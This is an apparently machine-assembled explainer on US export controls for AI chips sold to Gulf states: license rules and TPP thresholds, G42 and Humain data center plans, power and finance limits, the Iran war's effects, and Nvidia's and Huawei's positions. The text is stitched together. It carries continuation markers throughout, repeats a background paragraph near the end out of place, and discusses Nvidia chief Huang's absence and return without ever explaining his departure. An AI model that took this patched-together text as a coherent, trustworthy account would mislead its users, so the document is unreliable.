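# AI chips for the Gulf states: supply limits, US leverage and the terms of a deal

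## Background: AI chips, export licenses and what Gulf states want

The Gulf monarchies are using oil and gas wealth to try to establish themselves in the AI industry, mainly by building very large data centers. The most expensive components of these centers are AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. American companies design most of these chips, and since 2023 US rules have required a government license to ship advanced ones to any Gulf state. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) won a partial exemption in July 2026, but Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman have none. The licenses set conditions on who may hold and use the chips, and heads of state as well as export lawyers now deal with those conditions.

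### What the chips do

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs a piece of text through the model, measures the error in the model's prediction of the next word, works out how much each parameter contributed to that error, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of words. After training, the computer uses the model to answer users' requests, which is called inference, and the parameters stay fixed.

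Nearly all of the work in both cases consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. An ordinary processor does relatively few of these operations at once. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common type of AI chip, has thousands of arithmetic units that do them in parallel.

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips. By a common rule of thumb, training requires six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which required roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The chip Meta used, Nvidia's H100, peaks at just under 10¹⁵ operations per second and in practice sustains perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, a single H100 would have needed about 3,000 years, while 16,000 of them, the most Meta used, would need about ten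 weeks. Developers have since moved to larger training runs on faster chips.

A single answer at the inference stage takes very little computation by comparison, but serving a model is still difficult, partly because of memory. At one byte per parameter, the same Llama model takes up 405 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so storing one working copy takes six chips. A service with millions of users needs a great many copies. Inference is easier to spread across locations than training. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly and usually sit close together, while separate copies of a finished model can run in different cities, near their users.

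### From design to data center

Companies in several countries handle an AI chip before it does any work.

| Step | What happens | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits and write the software for programming them | Nvidia, then AMD, Google and other American companies |
| Fabrication | A factory prints the circuits on silicon wafers | TSMC in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML |
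| Memory | Manufacturers stack fast memory chips to feed the processor with data | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, then Micron in the United States |
| Packaging | A plant joins processor and memory into one unit | TSMC, with other Taiwanese and American firms |
| Server assembly | Manufacturers mount the units in racks with networking and cooling | Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta |
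| Data center | An operator supplies the building and power, and runs or rents out the machines | Amazon, Microsoft and Google |

Gulf companies enter the supply chain at the last step, where land, energy and long-term capital matter most, and have little presence in the earlier steps. Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala owns most of GlobalFoundries, a large American chipmaker, but the company stopped pursuing the most advanced manufacturing years ago and makes no leading AI processors. Even if a server bound for Riyadh never enters the United States, US law still applies to it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

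### The Gulf states and their AI companies

The Gulf Cooperation Council, a regional bloc founded in 1981, consists of six monarchies: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. All six have some kind of AI plan, but so far only the UAE and Saudi Arabia have plans large enough to make their chip orders a question of foreign policy.

The UAE started earlier, appointing a minister for AI in 2017. Abu Dhabi, the emirate with most of the oil and sovereign wealth, makes most of the decisions. Its main AI company is G42, founded in 2018. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser, and its subsidiary Core42 runs its cloud and computing infrastructure. MGX, a state-backed investment firm that Mubadala and G42 set up in 2024, invests in AI companies and data centers abroad, including Stargate, the OpenAI data center venture in the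 United States. Many of the same people run these organizations, so a promise from G42 about its suppliers or customers is in practice close to a promise from the Abu Dhabi government.

Saudi Arabia's effort grew out of Vision 2030, the 2016 plan to make the economy less dependent on oil. A government data and AI authority, SDAIA, oversees the national strategy, and most of the money comes from the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025 the fund launched Humain, a company chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman that is supposed to cover everything from data centers and cloud services to Arabic-language models. Humain has since been the main Saudi buyer of AI chips. The oil company Aramco and the data center developer DataVolt have their own projects.

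Neither country can easily catch up with American or Chinese companies in designing chips or building the best models. Both are betting that they can instead become hard to replace as investors and owners of computing capacity. They want companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to build data centers on Gulf land, buy Gulf power and serve the region from there. They also want to own chips through national companies, so that their governments control some computing power directly. An American regulator can let US companies run data centers in the Gulf without letting Gulf companies own the chips.

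### How a US export license works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern US exports of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act. They cover "dual-use" goods, meaning commercial products with possible military uses. Most such goods leave the United States without an individual license. Whether a shipment needs one depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it.

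An exporter begins by classifying the item. Each controlled product has a code, and the one for AI chips is 3A090, with a sister code, 4A090, for computers that contain them. The regulations use the term "advanced computing items" for the chips and servers together. The code covers GPUs, Google's tensor processing units, programmable chips and custom-made processors alike, so a buyer can't escape it by avoiding Nvidia. What matters is mostly a number, total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the definition:

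TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip scores differently at 8 and 16 bits, the higher score counts. The main threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits (600 × 8) or 300 trillion at 16 bits (300 × 16). Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores around 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Nvidia's newer chips score far higher.

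A second measure, performance density, catches smaller chips that a buyer could combine. It is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimeters, excluding parts made with older transistor designs. A data center chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls in the strictest category, 3A090.a, if its performance density is 5.92 or more. Somewhat weaker chips fall in a second category, 3A090.b. Gaming cards and other products not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt from both categories if their TPP is under 4,800.

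Whether a chip needs a license also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and one country can be in several. Group A:5 holds the most trusted partners. Group B is a broad list of countries that qualify for some license exceptions (standing permissions to ship without an individual license). Group D covers countries of concern: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Since November 2023, advanced AI chips have generally needed a license for shipment to any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 unless that country is also in A:5 or in A:6, a second tier of partners.

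In January 2025 BIS adopted a worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips, then announced in May that it would not enforce it. By mid-2026, according to the law firm Covington, BIS was applying the older country-based requirement, though the worldwide one remained in the regulations. According to Morrison Foerster's legal alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule of 19 November 2026 put the requirement for the three D groups back into the regulations and added five countries outside the Gulf.

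An exporter also needs a license to ship chips to a company if that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the chips will be located. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) says this rule dates from November 2023 and still applies. Without it, a Chinese firm could open a subsidiary in a country with no license requirement and buy chips there.

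If a license is necessary, the seller usually applies, naming the buyer and the end users and explaining what they will do with the goods. For AI chips, the applicant must also attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract and state the combined TPP of everything in the order, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748—Unique Application and Submission Requirements*. Ten thousand H100s would come to about 158 million. BIS then generally limits the license to the quantity on the purchase order, so a Gulf company can't get approval for a large number of chips and arrange the purchase later.

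BIS's *Part 750* sets a timetable for the review. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must decide it, ask for more information, return it or refer it to other agencies, chiefly the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Those agencies have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. An agency that recommends denial must cite its legal grounds, and one that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go up through three interagency committees, the last chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, and then to the president. The whole process is supposed to take no more than 90 days.

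A licensing decision can take much longer than 90 days, because some delays don't count toward the limit. These include properly requested checks of the buyer and any delay the applicant agrees to. The exception most relevant to the Gulf covers written assurances from the buyer's government about how the goods will be used, which BIS can require before approval. The State Department has ten days to request the assurance, but the rules set no deadline for the foreign government to answer. A commercial application for servers can therefore turn into a negotiation between two governments.

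A refusal can also lead to bargaining. Before denying a license, BIS sends the applicant a notice saying what changes, if any, would make it reconsider, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. An approval covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and BIS can attach conditions. For example, a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, required the buyer to screen its customers so that unauthorized parties could not use the chips over a network. The controls still apply after delivery. Transferring the chips to another company in the same country can require a new license, and BIS can revoke any license without notice.

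### Where the Gulf states stood before 2026

All six Gulf states were in Group B and also in D:3 and D:4, for reasons unrelated to AI. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) already listed Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Oman under the chemical and missile headings in November of that year. When BIS widened its chip controls in 2023, it reused the existing lists, so the wider controls also covered the Gulf states.

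The Gulf states needed licenses for AI chips because they were listed in D:4. The UAE's membership in Group B let it receive certain other items under standing exceptions, as BIS recounts in the Federal Register notice *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, but the two main exceptions for Group B countries don't apply to AI chips. Israel is also in D:4 in the current table, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*, but it is in A:6 as well, which lifts the country-based requirement. No Gulf state was in A:5 or A:6. Malaysia, in none of the D groups, could in practice import the same chips without a license until November 2026, provided the recipient had no Chinese parent.

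The license requirement depended on where the chips were going, so it applied to American companies too. Like G42, Microsoft needed a license to put advanced chips in its own data centers in the UAE. This gave US officials a say over nearly every large AI project in the Gulf, and they could ask for tighter security, a break with Chinese suppliers, and money for data centers in the United States in return. The Gulf governments had requests of their own. They could offer to pay for infrastructure that American AI companies wanted built and to find the power for it quickly. They could also take their business to Chinese suppliers if Washington refused, though how good that option was is debatable.

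## How far chip supply limits Gulf plans

Control over chips gives Washington leverage only if a lack of chips is what holds Gulf projects back. That was largely the case until mid-2026, because US licenses covered only a small part of what G42 and Humain wanted to buy. Since July 2026, approved organizations in the UAE have not needed individual licenses, and war, construction and demand now limit projects there more than chip supply does. Saudi Arabia still needs licenses, but it also hasn't built most of the data halls and power lines that large deliveries would require.

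### From chips to megawatts

Developers announce data centers in megawatts (MW) and export licenses count chips, so comparing the two takes a conversion rate. Humain's plan of October 2026 provides one. According to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, the company intends to install about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs in up to 84 MW of capacity:

84 MW ÷ 27,000 chips ≈ 3.1 kilowatts (kW) per chip

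The chip draws only part of that power. The rest goes to the ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment around it, and probably to cooling.

Power use per chip varies by generation. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) lists about 6,000 Blackwell B300 chips in 14 MW, or 2.3 kW each, followed by about 21,000 chips of the newer Vera Rubin generation in 70 MW, or 3.3 kW each. The US counted its 2025 licenses in GB300s. A newswire release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that a 72-chip GB300 system draws about 140 kW, or just under 2 kW per chip, before cooling.

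| Gulf plan | Power | Chips at 3.1 kW | Chips at 2 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW | 65,000 | 100,000 |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW | 320,000 | 500,000 |
| Humain's target for 2030 | 3 GW | 970,000 | 1.5 million |
| UAE–US AI Campus, complete | 5 GW | 1.6 million | 2.5 million |

In November 2025, the US authorized 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain. Each company's chips would use about 110 MW at Humain's average rate, or 70 MW at the lower rate. Chip counts also understate progress between generations, because a site full of Vera Rubin chips holds fewer chips than the same site full of GB300s but does more computing.

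### What was running by late 2026

Very little of the announced capacity was in use. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 1 GW data center as the start of a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the data center, called Stargate UAE, through its subsidiary Khazna, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it.

The first 200 MW of the UAE-US AI campus was due in 2026. On 8 December, Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings for this phase and was starting to test the power, cooling and equipment before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The first 4 percent of the campus was therefore close to opening. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports that Khazna was also preparing to hand over a separate 100 MW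 site in the emirate of Ajman.

Saudi Arabia had some chips at work by September. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes a system of AMD processors, run with Humain and Cisco, that was already serving customers. The three companies plan up to 250 MW more from 2027. Most other Saudi projects were at an earlier stage:

- At Oxagon, the industrial zone of the Neom development on the Red Sea, Humain and DataVolt had begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
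- In Riyadh, Humain was inviting bids for a 100 MW center. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the construction contract at about $1 billion.
- For a 6 GW campus, Humain had chosen an infrastructure contractor, MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports.

These totals are hard to add up because they may overlap. In May 2025 NVIDIA announced that Humain would build up to 500 MW over five years with several hundred thousand GPUs. That November Humain raised the number of GPUs to as many as 600,000 over three years, some of them in the United States. EconoTimes notes that Humain hasn't said whether the 84 MW plan counts toward those earlier targets. Even if the plan is entirely new capacity, Humain would need about 36 of that size to reach 3 GW.

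### US permission and worldwide scarcity

For the first year after the 2025 announcements, US permission tightly limited the Gulf's chip supply. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in an American law and policy journal, compares the licenses with the requests. G42 was licensed for 35,000 chips, about four months' worth of the 100,000 a year it had sought. Humain was also licensed for 35,000, about 6 percent of the 600,000 it had announced. Deliveries were slower still, and by July 2026 only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42.

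A license doesn't guarantee delivery. Every large buyer depends on the same few chip factories, packaging plants and memory makers. SK Hynix, the largest supplier of memory for AI chips, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire 2026 output. Nvidia said the same month that it expected about $500 billion of business from its Blackwell and Rubin generations through the end of 2026. New memory and packaging plants take years to build. Until they open, suppliers decide how to divide the limited output, and they have reason to favor large, regular customers with buildings ready for the chips.

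How much this hurts the Gulf depends on the size of the order. A Saudi loan allows a rough estimate. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for GPUs covering about 25 MW. At 3.1 kW per chip that is about 8,000 chips, or $36,000 each if the loan pays for all of them. On that price:

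- 35,000 chips cost about $1.3 billion, a quarter of one percent of Nvidia's $500 billion.
- 1.6 million chips, enough for the 5 GW campus, cost about $58 billion, or some 12 percent.

Nvidia could probably find the number of chips the US licensed in 2025 for a favored customer in any quarter. The full Gulf plans would make Abu Dhabi one of the largest buyers in the world, competing directly with Microsoft, Meta and the other big American companies. Worldwide scarcity is therefore a minor limit on the licensed sales but a serious one on the full plans. American partners may help, since Oracle already buys chips in bulk and can bring some of its own supply.

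### Power, money, customers and staff

The Gulf has plenty of fuel, but a data center needs electricity at a particular place at every hour. All the UAE's data centers together used about 3 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate that IT Business Net cites. At full load the first phase of Stargate UAE alone would use about 2.1 TWh a year, including cooling. The complete campus is a different order of demand:

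5 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 44 TWh a year

That is a quarter of the 173 TWh the whole country used in 2025. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) gives the same share for the campus. Adding 18 percent for cooling and other overheads brings the share to 30 percent. Both figures are upper bounds, because no data center runs at full power all year. Power would be hardest to supply on summer nights, when air conditioning is running across the emirate and solar farms produce nothing. G42 plans to use nuclear and gas power as well as solar.

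Nexithon Technologies argues that grid connections are scarcer than chips in Saudi Arabia. The same fund's second loan to Humain gives this some support. The loan, up to $373 million, pays for substations and lines sized for 1 GW, forty times the capacity that the GPU loan covers. But lines and substations take years to build and last for decades, while chips lose value quickly, so it would make sense for a developer to build the grid first and buy chips in small lots even if it could get as many as it wanted.

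Finance limits Gulf plans more than the region's reputation for wealth suggests. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026, citing Reuters) puts the cost of Stargate UAE's 1 GW at $30 billion. At that rate, Humain's 3 GW would cost $90 billion. *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the company has lined up the two loans and 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in contributions connected with Aramco's purchase of a 49 percent stake. Together they would cover less than 4 percent of the cost. The owners could put in much more, but lenders to data centers usually want signed customers first.

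Humain has few customers so far. Its first at Oxagon is Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, which signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW of a planned 360 MW, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Operations there will start in late 2027 at the earliest. Another 50 MW, from the 84 MW Nvidia plan, is for an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) doesn't name. Both deals suggest that Saudi capacity depends heavily on foreign demand, and local demand looks much weaker.

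The UAE has OpenAI as an operator and a government that wants AI agents in half of its operations within two years. The country's export plans are vaguer. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has talked of reaching four billion people through the UAE's network connections, but EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) found no named overseas customers and no revenue forecast.

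Both countries also need engineers. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 percent in the United States. A workforce made up mostly of migrants can grow or shrink quickly.

### The war with Iran

The war began in February 2026 with US and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. A ceasefire later collapsed, and in July Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. The Straits Times reports that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

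In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has been attacked. Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was quietly revising the 5 GW project. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centers around the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and putting the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. The first phase was to go ahead with some added protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned, but also that the project's details were under continuous review.

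Dispersal makes the project harder to destroy, but each site needs its own grid connection, backup power and guards. Dispersal also hampers training more than inference.

The war has weakened the UAE's main selling point to foreign developers, which was speed. Using a cost model, two Just Security contributors found that connecting a 100 MW data center in the UAE took about 22 months before the war, compared with two years in the United States. They then assumed that the war would add a six-month delay, raise construction costs, excluding computing equipment, by 10 percent, and require war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment each year. Under those assumptions, which they call relatively conservative, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States. The insurance alone would cost $150 million a year on a $30 billion project. A state-owned developer might accept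 lower returns to have computing power at home, but a company like Microsoft has less reason to.

### What a shortage costs, and what renting can replace

A shortage of chips mainly slows training. A GB300 peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so at 40 percent efficiency it sustains about 10¹⁵. The 35,000 chips in one company's license could repeat Meta's Llama 3.1 training run in about 13 days. A run ten times larger would take four months, and one a hundred times larger would take almost three and a half years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. A complete Stargate UAE with 320,000 of the same chips could do the largest run in under five months. The licensed chips were enough to build a respectable national model but not to keep up with the leading American companies, especially since a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving users.

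For inference, the harm from a shortage grows with the number of users. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so two can hold a copy of the largest Llama 3.1 model at one byte per parameter, and 35,000 can hold 17,500 copies. If that isn't enough, the operator can slow responses, limit use, switch to a smaller model or add weaker or older chips. The operator loses customers and revenue, but later deliveries can fix the shortage.

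A Gulf developer can meet much of its need for training chips by renting them abroad. The license requirement applied to shipments, so a Gulf company could generally rent chips in America that it could not import. Two Abu Dhabi developers did this in 2023. G42 and its partners trained Jais, an Arabic and English model, on a supercomputer in California built by the American company Cerebras. The Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon 180B model on as many as 4,096 Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The owner of a finished model can bring it home as a file if the license and the law allow.

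Rented inference also works well for ordinary services, because a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters to someone using a chatbot. It works less well for military or government data that has to stay in the country. It also doesn't provide the local industry that Abu Dhabi and Riyadh want, and it offers no protection in a dispute, since the provider or its government can end the service. But the war has strengthened the case for keeping some capacity abroad, out of range of Iranian missiles. MGX has been investing in a Paris data center project with the French AI company Mistral.

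### Whether permission is still the main obstacle

The argument that US export approval is the main obstacle is based on the period from 2025 to mid-2026, when both countries had money and signed deals but few chips. Later reporting also supports it. Hancock reports that after a leadership crisis at Nvidia in November 2026, Gulf governments were more immediately concerned about whether Washington would become more reluctant to approve exports. Some members of Congress were using the crisis to push for tighter chip controls.

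Just Security disagrees about the period since July. It argues that the UAE received, on paper, nearly everything it had asked for, but that war and a lack of talent and capacity may now keep it from using the opportunity. It also cites signs of weakening demand for the most advanced chips, including a shift in new Gulf deals toward applying existing models.

The construction record mostly supports this second view for Abu Dhabi. When the July rule took effect, the campus had no finished building that could house 100,000 chips, and it didn't have one until December. Any extra chips delivered that summer would have had to go elsewhere. This evidence isn't conclusive, because developers pace construction to the deliveries they expect, and faster licensing in 2025 might have led G42 to build faster. Still, the buildings took about 19 months from groundbreaking to completion, which is normal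 for the UAE and gives little sign that the project stood idle waiting for chips.

Saudi Arabia is harder to judge. Humain plans to use 27,000 chips, fewer than the 35,000 the US authorized in 2025, so in the near term it may well be limited by buildings and customers rather than chips. But the license is measured in GB300s, and a faster Vera Rubin chip could use up more of the allowance. Humain's 2030 target would take nearly a million chips, and unless the rules change, it will need American permission for almost all of them.

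## Why American chip design gives Washington leverage

Gulf companies buy nearly all their AI chips from American designers, and US law applies to those chips wherever they are made. The US government can therefore delay a Gulf data center that it doesn't own, fund or host, although the Gulf states have some leverage of their own. It has much more control over chips that haven't been delivered than over chips already running.

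### Who designs the chips

Nvidia is by far the largest designer of AI chips, but estimates of its share run from 39 to 90 percent because they measure different things. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts Nvidia at about 90 percent of the AI chip market. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts it at about three-fifths of AI computing power. The three-fifths figure probably includes the many chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. Those chips never appear as sales to an outside buyer.

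Nvidia's share of future orders looks smaller still. Eastmoney's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026) reports an estimate by Michael Cembalest, a strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, that Nvidia GPUs make up only 39 percent of the computing infrastructure that leading AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have contracted to buy. Nvidia took 83 percent of AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025.

Most of the business Nvidia is losing goes to other American companies. The research group Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) reached about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. In October, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first big cloud company outside Google to offer them, and a securities filing showed that Anthropic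 had roughly $400 billion of computing commitments tied to them. AMD's data center revenue more than doubled in a year to $6.7 billion a quarter, according to Huxiu. Qualcomm and Cerebras are much smaller competitors, but both have signed up Gulf customers.

Nvidia could lose a lot of its market without Washington losing much leverage. A large non-American supplier would weaken the US position, and the only candidates of any size are Chinese, led by Huawei.

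### What ties customers to the hardware

Nvidia's customers depend on its software as well as its chips. A developer usually writes an AI model in a framework such as PyTorch. When the program multiplies two large tables of numbers, the framework calls a library that Nvidia has tuned for the chip. That library runs on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, which dates from 2007 and doesn't run on other companies' chips.

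A developer that moves to another chip has to replace those libraries and rewrite any code its own engineers wrote in CUDA. The engineers then have to check that the model still learns properly and retune how thousands of chips exchange results. AMD, Google and Huawei each have their own software for this, but each has had fewer outside users to find bugs.

*State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, from the investment firm behind Air Street Press, counts the chips that researchers name in published papers. Nvidia's chips still dominate. Papers citing AMD chips rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, and those citing Huawei's Ascend 910 rose from 137 to 213, while citations of TPUs fell by 7 percent. These counts are limited evidence of commercial use, which was growing very quickly for TPUs over the same period. The biggest AI companies publish little about their hardware and can afford engineers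 to support two or three kinds of chip.

Gulf companies are short of the engineers needed to switch chips, so the cost of switching is probably a bigger burden for them than for OpenAI. AI coding tools are reducing that cost for everyone. Software lock-in gives the US government no legal power, but it makes Huawei a more expensive alternative than its chip prices suggest.

### How US law reaches a server built in Taiwan

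Suppose Humain orders a rack of GB300s. Nvidia's engineers design the chip in California. TSMC makes it in Taiwan with memory from South Korea, and a Taiwanese company assembles the rack and ships it straight to Riyadh. The rack never enters the United States. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the reach of the export regulations, still brings it under US control through the foreign direct product rule. The rule asks about the product, the way it was made and where it is going:

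1. **Product.** The rule covers chips and computers on the control list. The GB300 falls under 3A090 and the rack under 4A090.
2. **Production.** American technology or software must have played a direct part. This can happen in two ways. The chip can be the direct product of controlled American technology or software. Or the factory, or a major component of it, can itself be a product of American technology. TSMC's factories contain machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American companies, so its chips qualify.
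3. **Destination.** The seller must know that the product is going to "any location worldwide", which excludes nowhere.

The rack is therefore "subject to the EAR". Shipping it from Taiwan to Saudi Arabia counts as a "reexport", which needs a license because Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4. The same rack could go to France without a license.

If Humain later handed the rack to another Saudi company, or put it to a different use, BIS would treat that as an "in-country transfer". Sending it on to Egypt would be another reexport.

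The destination test in the original 2022 rule for AI chips was aimed at China. BIS extended it in stages until it covered the world in January 2025. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope in November 2026 when it repealed most of the January 2025 regulation.

The production test makes the designer's nationality less important. If a company in Abu Dhabi or Munich designed a powerful AI chip and had TSMC make it, the chip would fall under the same rule. IBTimes Australia's *10 Best AI Chip Makers 2026* puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chip production at nearly 90 percent. Its main competitors, Samsung and Intel, also use American machines. According to Huxiu, about 150 start-ups are developing AI chips, drawn partly by Nvidia's 75 percent profit margin. But a Gulf buyer couldn't avoid the license requirement by turning to one of them unless the chips were made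 in a factory without American tools. American dominance in design leaves Gulf companies with few other sellers, and a new seller wouldn't solve the problem because it would still rely on American manufacturing tools and design software.

Foreign companies obey the rule because the US can fine them and cut them off from American suppliers and customers. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in 2020, after the US widened an earlier version of the rule. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for selling its foreign-made drives to Huawei.

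Enforcement is weaker against sellers who hide their sales. *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East*, from the Washington think tank American Security Project, cites large smuggling networks and a $20 million cut in BIS's budget in 2025. The Commerce Department had asked for an increase from $171 million to $303 million. Smugglers can supply a Chinese laboratory with a few thousand chips, but they are little help to a state company that wants hundreds of thousands under warranty, in a building that satellites can see.

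### Changing suppliers, and the crisis at Nvidia

Humain has bought AMD systems as well as Nvidia's. Buying from both lets a customer bargain over prices and gives it another source if one company runs short. The license requirement doesn't change, because the thresholds are based on performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100. Under the US formula, that gives it a TPP of about 36,000, more than seven times the main threshold.

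Washington has leverage over Gulf AI projects because American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the advanced chips those projects need. TSMC makes many of these chips in Taiwan, but US export controls still apply to them. In October 2023, the Commerce Department extended its licensing requirements for advanced AI chips to more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Washington can therefore limit how many chips Gulf buyers receive and attach conditions to their sale. In November 2025, it authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

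While Huang was gone, Hancock asked two specialists what his departure would mean for the Gulf. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thought the contracts were safe because they rested on agreements between governments, though he expected the relationship to lose some momentum. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honor its contracts but focus more on compliance and announce fewer new deals. Huang had personally persuaded Gulf rulers of the value of national AI infrastructure, and Winter-Levy thought his connections would be hard to replace quickly.

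Huang's return removed the most immediate worry, but competitors may still benefit, since AMD and others were winning customers before he resigned, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*. By early December Amazon was also preparing to sell its own chips for use outside its data centers, according to TMTPost's *黄仁勋现身GTC时，阿莫迪的“扫黄联盟”又出狠招*. A Gulf company worried about Nvidia's management therefore has more alternative suppliers than it did a year ago.

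The political risk is harder to spread because the chip-control bills that members of Congress promoted during the affair would also affect Nvidia's competitors. Washington also became partly involved in Nvidia's choice of chief executive. NPR reported that the company's board cited input from the US government when it said that Huang's return posed no security risk, and that President Trump claimed credit for the return.

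### Huawei as an alternative

Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, and the gap between the two companies' fastest chips is widening. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, peaks at about 0.8 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, which is slower than Nvidia's H100 from 2022 and about a third of the speed of a GB300. Huawei's published plans for 2026 centered on the Ascend 950 series, which performs 1 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. The GB300 performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, and Nvidia's new Rubin chip about 17 × 10¹⁵.

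Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system contains 384 Ascend 910Cs. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system could do about 1.7 times as much computing as a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s while drawing nearly four times the power, so it uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. Cheap energy makes this less of a handicap in the Gulf than almost anywhere else, but a developer would still need more than twice the grid capacity to match a 200 MW site full of Nvidia systems.

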